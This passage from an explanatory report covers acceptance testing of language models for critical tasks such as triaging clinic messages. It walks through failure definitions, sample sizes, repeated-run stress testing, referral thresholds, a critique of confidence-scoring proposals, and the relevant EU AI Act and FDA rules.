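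The largest effects of rewording in medicine and law come mostly from models that have since been replaced. The legal tests and the two studies of altered patient messages used GPT-4, GPT-4o and open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. Rewording added much less variation beyond ordinary noise in the tests of treatment questions and ethical dilemmas, which included newer models such as GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. But those tests used different tasks, so the smaller effects don't show that newer models would do better on the insurance disputes or the altered patient messages.

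Researchers can't always recheck an older result. In the eating disorder study, they had to leave two Claude configurations out of the temperature comparison because those model versions were no longer available.

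## How to decide whether a model may be used for a critical task

Anyone who wants to use a model for a critical task needs to know how often it will make harmful mistakes and how many of them people will catch in time. An acceptance test measures both before the system goes into use. The testers should fix the pass mark before they see any results, and then work through these steps in order:

1. Define a harmful reversal and decide how many are acceptable.
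2. Draw cases from real use and have experts agree on the correct answers.
3. Run several variants of each case several times, at the settings the finished system will use.
4. Compare the reported confidence with how often the answers were right.
5. Set a rule for referring cases to a person.
6. Repeat the test after every change of model, prompt or settings.

### Defining a harmful reversal

Suppose a clinic wants a model to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. If rewording a message changes the answer from routine to urgent, a nurse loses a few minutes. A change from urgent to routine could delay emergency care, so the clinic should define that as a harmful reversal and count the other kind separately. It also needs to count urgent messages that the model calls routine every time, which are not reversals but are at least as dangerous.

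The definition of failure can affect the measured failure rate as much as the choice of model does. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) sent harmful requests to several models and had an LLM judge classify the responses. The table shows the failure rates of two small open models, Google's Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, under three definitions of failure.

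| What counts as a failure | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Gemma's rate divided by GPT-OSS's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful content, or no explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Either of these, or incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Most of Gemma's failures were responses that did not explicitly refuse. The judge's instructions counted these as failures even if the content was safe. A company that cares only about dangerous instructions would use the first row, while one whose customers need readable replies would use the last.

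### How many cases the test needs

Failure rates also depend on the prompts. At temperature zero, Gemma failed 5.5% of the time on the prompts Broadwater used to calibrate the method and 19.5% of the time on those in the main test. The clinic should therefore test the model on its own patients' messages, without correcting typos or filling in missing details.

If the clinic finds no harmful reversals, the true rate could still be above zero. When a fraction p of cases would produce one, the chance of finding none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

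p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 cases with no reversals, p is 0.99%. It is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases, which here gives 1%. Each reversal the test finds raises the number of cases needed to support the same claim.

| Harmful reversals found | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 300 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 470 | About 4,700 |
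| 2 | About 630 | About 6,300 |

Only urgent messages can produce the harmful reversal in this example, so only they count toward the sample size. If 5% of messages are urgent, a random sample of 300 will contain about 15 urgent ones. Finding no harmful reversals among those 15 shows only that the rate is below about 18%. To show that it is below about 1%, the clinic needs 300 urgent messages with no harmful reversals, which could mean searching through 6,000 messages. Even a 1% rate may be too high, because a clinic that receives 200 urgent messages a week could misjudge two of them each week.

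Variants of one message do not count as new cases. Suppose the clinic takes 30 urgent messages, writes ten variants of each and finds no harmful reversals in 300 answers. Because answers to variants of one message tend to be alike, these 300 contain less information than answers to 300 separate messages would. A standard correction estimates how many independent cases they are worth:

effective cases = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

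Here N is the number of answers, m is the number of variants per message, and ρ is the correlation between answers to variants of the same message. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 answers count as 300 / 5.5, or about 55, independent cases, and the upper limit is 5.3%. The clinic can't estimate ρ from a test with no reversals, so the safe choice is to count only the 30 messages, which raises the upper limit to 9.5%.

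### Failures that appear only under repeated use

Variants and repeats are still necessary, because a single run can miss an error that the model makes only occasionally. The clinic could run 300 urgent messages in four variants, five times each, for 6,000 answers. It would count a message as failed if the model called it routine in any of its 20 answers. This design also lets the clinic separate the effect of wording from sampling noise.

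Twenty answers per message can still miss a rare failure. If the model would call an urgent message routine in 2% of runs, there is a 67% chance that all 20 answers will be right. So if no messages fail, this shows only that fewer than about 1% of urgent messages would fail a test of this size. Some of the messages that passed may still fail occasionally in use.

Broadwater's Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing is a method for finding such failures. It is modeled on reliability engineering, where engineers expose electronics to heat and vibration to reveal hidden faults quickly. The main test used 90 prompts on four models, including GPT-4o. The prompts came from 18 categories of risk, such as fraud and privacy violations. Broadwater first ran each prompt three times at temperature zero, to imitate ordinary testing, and then 100 times.

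For all four models, the share of prompts with no failures was lower in the longer test. Some drop is unavoidable, because a prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing three runs but only a 0.6% chance of passing 100. A developer who relies on three runs could list such a prompt as safe, although users would see it fail regularly.

Broadwater also concludes that short tests can greatly understate the overall risk. In the three-run test, Gemma scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS 0.989, where 1 means every response was safe. In the 100-run test, under the broadest definition, Gemma's failure rate was 2.5 times as high as that of GPT-OSS. But the number of runs can't explain the difference between the two tests' results, because an average over three runs of each prompt is noisier than one over 100 but isn't systematically higher or lower.

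Broadwater's scale gave one point to a safe response, half a point to one without an explicit refusal and nothing to other failures. In the 100-run test, 80.5% of Gemma's responses were safe and 14.1% lacked an explicit refusal, which gives a score of 0.805 + 0.5 × 0.141 = 0.88. In the other test, Gemma scored 0.978 over 270 responses to the same prompts, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Something else probably differed between the tests, such as the scoring. The results support using repeats to find prompts that fail occasionally, but they don't show that short tests underestimate the average failure rate.

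The test also shows why a model should be evaluated at the settings the finished system will use. GPT-OSS failed about 8% of the time at temperature zero and about 3% at 0.8, while the other three models' failure rates changed little. A tester who chose temperature zero as the cautious option would have overstated the risk of running GPT-OSS at 0.8.

Broadwater estimates the number of failures in use by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. For Gemma, this gives about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries if every query resembles the harmful requests in the test. If only one in 100 does, and the model handles the rest safely, the estimate falls to about 195.

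Repeating prompts is cheap compared with getting expert labels. According to Broadwater, running and judging 225 prompts 50 times each costs about $0.95 per model, compared with $0.06 for three times each. The failure rates changed little after 20 to 50 runs per prompt, so with a larger test budget it is usually better to spend the money on more cases than on more repeats.

### When to refer a case to a person

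The system should act on an answer only if the expected cost of a mistake is lower than the cost of asking a person. If p is the chance that the answer is right, this means

(1 − p) × cost of a wrong action < cost of a referral

or

p > 1 − (cost of a referral / cost of a wrong action)

If a wrong action is 20 times as bad as a referral, the system should act only when the true chance of being right is above 1 − 1/20, or 95%. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 99%.

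An answer can fall short of the 95% threshold even when the model states 95% confidence. In Dai and Wang's test, GPT-5.2 was right in 85% of the cases where it stated 95%. Acting on 100 such answers would produce 15 wrong actions, which together are as bad as 300 referrals. Referring all 100 to a person would be a third as bad.

The clinic therefore has to measure how often the model is right at each level of confidence. To show with 95% confidence that a group of answers is more than 95% accurate, the clinic needs 59 labelled answers with no errors, 93 with one error or 181 with four. If the true accuracy is 97%, it will probably need several hundred. Recalibration can then replace the model's stated confidence with the measured accuracy. If no group of answers is accurate enough, the system has to refer them all.

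These thresholds assume the person is always right. If the person makes the same costly mistake in 3% of referred cases, each referral costs 1 + 0.03 × 20 = 1.6 times its basic price, and the threshold falls from 95% to 92%.

The system can also run each message several times and refer it to a nurse if the answers differ. Suppose the model is right on 94% of 1,000 messages, and five runs of each message give differing answers for 100 of them. The nurse then receives those 100 messages, including 30 of the 60 that the model would have got wrong. Costs in the table are measured in referrals, exclude the price of the extra runs and are calculated as if the nurse is always right.

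| Rule | Referrals | Wrong actions | Cost if a wrong action costs 20 | Cost if a wrong action costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every answer | 0 | 60 | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| Refer every message | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refer when the repeats differ | 100 | 30 | 700 | 3,100 |

If a wrong action is as bad as 20 referrals, the clinic does best to refer only the cases where the five repeats disagree. If it is as bad as 100 referrals, the clinic does better to refer every case, because all five repeats agreed on 30 wrong answers, which referring only the disagreements would miss.

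### A proposal to multiply three scores

A user who has no labelled answers might look for other signs that a model can be trusted. In late 2025 Jadair, an aerospace engineer, proposed adapting a practice from aerospace, where engineers rely on a model only within the range of conditions in which physical tests have confirmed it. Jadair suggested scoring a language model's answer in three ways:

- Coverage is how much of the training data deals with the topic.
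- Proximity is how close the particular question is to that data.
- Stability is how little the answer changes when the question or the data changes slightly.

The overall confidence is the product of the three scores. For a patient who asks whether their symptoms mean Lyme disease, Jadair's illustrative scores give 0.95 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.12, or 12%. For a question about the minimum wire gauge on a 20-amp circuit, all three scores are 0.95, which gives 86%.

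Multiplying the three scores gives the chance of a right answer only if the answer is right exactly when all three conditions hold, and if those conditions are independent. They probably aren't independent, because a model with little training data close to a question is also likely to give unstable answers to it. Multiplying then lowers the result twice for the same weakness. If the scores are probabilities but we don't know how they are related, the chance that all three conditions hold could be anywhere from 0% to 25% for the Lyme question and from 85% to 95% for the wire question. Jadair acknowledged that the three factors are related and that a real system would need a more rigorous way to combine them.

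The formula would also be hard to use with a threshold based on how much worse a wrong action is than a referral. The highest score Jadair assigned in any category was 95%, so the product cannot exceed 86%. If a wrong action is as bad as 20 referrals, the system would refer every question to a person, including the one about wire.

### Testing stability on sports leagues

Companies rarely disclose what their training data contains, so users can't measure coverage or proximity directly. In a follow-up, *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications* (2026), Jadair looked for signs that a user can observe. The main question was the total playing time, in hours, of a sports league's season ending in 2023, including playoffs but not overtime. Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok 4.2 Fast answered it for eight leagues, with web search on. Each model answered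 five times per league in each of two runs, giving 320 answers in 64 groups of five.

Another 320 questions tested what the models knew without web search. They were about the winning team's score in the league's final in five different years. If a model refused to answer, Jadair took this as a sign that its training data did not cover the topic and removed the group from the analysis.

The table shows how well each signal predicted a group's average accuracy. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight-line fit to the signal explains.

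| Signal | Groups | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 64 | 0.02 |
| Stability over five repeats | 64 | 0.94 |
| Stability, after removing groups with refusals | 52 | 0.995 |

The first result fits other evidence that stated confidence is a poor guide to which answers are right. In one case, Gemini stated 90% confidence in an answer that was off by almost 30%. However, Jadair measured accuracy by how close a number was to the truth, so an answer that was 2% too high scored 98%. The models' stated confidence most naturally means the chance that the answer is correct, so the R² of 0.02 isn't a standard measure of calibration or discrimination.

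The high figures for stability result largely from how Jadair defined accuracy and stability. Stability is one minus the ratio of the five answers' standard deviation to their mean. If four answers are right and the fifth is off by a fraction d, average accuracy is 1 − 0.2d and stability is about 1 − 0.45d. Both fall as d grows, and plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. The table applies these definitions to a league whose true playing time is 1,000 hours.

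| Five answers, in hours | Average accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Four of 1,000 and one of 900 | 98% | 95% |
| Four of 1,000 and one of 700 | 94% | 86% |
| One of 1,000 and four of 700 | 76% | 82% |
| All 700 | 70% | 100% |

A test in which most groups look like the first three rows will produce a very high R². That result shows that the errors were mostly isolated for these models and this question, but not that stable answers are right, because a model can be perfectly stable while repeating the same mistake, as in the last row.

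Some of the models repeated their mistakes. The five groups furthest from the trend all came from Finnish women's basketball and Swedish hockey, which have little coverage online. In four of these groups, the answers were more consistent than their accuracy would suggest. In some cases the model did not recall or look up the number of games in the season, and its guesses were consistently too high. A user who relied on consistency alone would have trusted these answers.

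Removing groups with refusals raised R² to 0.995, but this filter has had only a weak test. Jadair developed it on the first half of the data and checked it on the second, which used the same eight leagues and the same question. The largest error in predicted accuracy in that check was 3.6%. The filter could also fail with a model that rarely refuses. For example, Gemini 3 Flash answered 69% of the questions about finals played after its training data ended, even though it could only guess.

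Five repeats are also too few to rule out an occasional error. If a model makes a mistake in 20% of runs, there is a 33% chance that the mistake won't appear in any of the five. Because Jadair repeated identical prompts, the results also don't cover errors that appear only when a user words the question differently.

Asking a few easy questions first is still a quick way to find topics on which a model should not be used. There is good reason to refer a case to a person if the model's answers differ when the question is repeated, and to act on unanimous answers only if labelled cases show that such answers are accurate enough. With a threshold of 95%, for example, the model could get at most eight of 300 unanimous answers wrong.

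### Retesting after a change

A pass applies only to the combination of model, prompt and settings that the clinic tested, so changing any of them calls for a new test.

A bad system can pass a test by luck, and repeated testing makes this more likely. A system with a true harmful reversal rate of 1% has a 5% chance of showing none in 300 cases. If a developer tries ten prompts that all have this rate, each on 300 fresh cases, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. Developers should therefore choose the prompt on one set of cases and run the acceptance test on another, which should exclude any cases they have used to fix errors.

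A provider may also change a model without telling its customers. In 2024, Innolitics, a consultancy for makers of medical software, asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) whether rerunning a test every night would be enough to catch such changes (*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). That depends on how many cases the test includes. If an update makes 2% of cases fail, a rerun with 50 randomly chosen cases has a 64% chance of including at least one failing case. With 150 cases, the chance is 95%.

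### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act has the most direct legal requirements, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists examples such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or assesses credit, and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery. *Article 15* of the Act requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

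Article 15 also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those that arise from interaction with people. These could reasonably include sensitivity to how users word their questions, although the article doesn't mention wording. An acceptance test can supply evidence of robustness, but the article sets no numerical threshold for a sufficient result and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

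These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives delays in preparing technical standards as one reason.

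In the United States, the FDA is considering more specific tests for medical devices that use generative AI. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, released in August 2026, is a discussion paper and creates no requirements. Its proposals, as Innolitics summarises them, resemble several steps of the acceptance test:

- Manufacturers would test the finished device as they intend to deploy it, instead of the underlying model alone.
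- Tests of robustness would include repeated runs, paraphrases, changes in the order of the input and long conversations.
- False confidence about disputed or outdated medical information would count as a safety failure.
- Referring too many patients would count as a harm, as would referring too few.
- The amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the device acts and how serious a wrong output would be.

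The paper also describes ways to test a device in a clinic before anyone relies on it. One is a shadow deployment, in which the device processes real cases but the staff treating the patients don't see its outputs. The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval if manufacturers monitor their devices more closely afterwards. Innolitics supports this, but it sells services to these manufacturers. The consultation closed in October, and RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that it drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice.

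The FDA already has final guidance on updates to devices that use AI. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes. Once the FDA has authorised the device with this plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one. Other changes may still require one. Updates that the model's provider makes on its own schedule are harder to plan for, and the discussion paper includes the question of how manufacturers should handle them.

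A manufacturer can also reduce the risk by giving the model less to decide. In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, a device with a narrow language-model function that works under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics describes it as a conversational system built around a fixed protocol. Rewording a message can't change the protocol's rules, but the developer still has to test whether the model extracts the same facts from different wordings.
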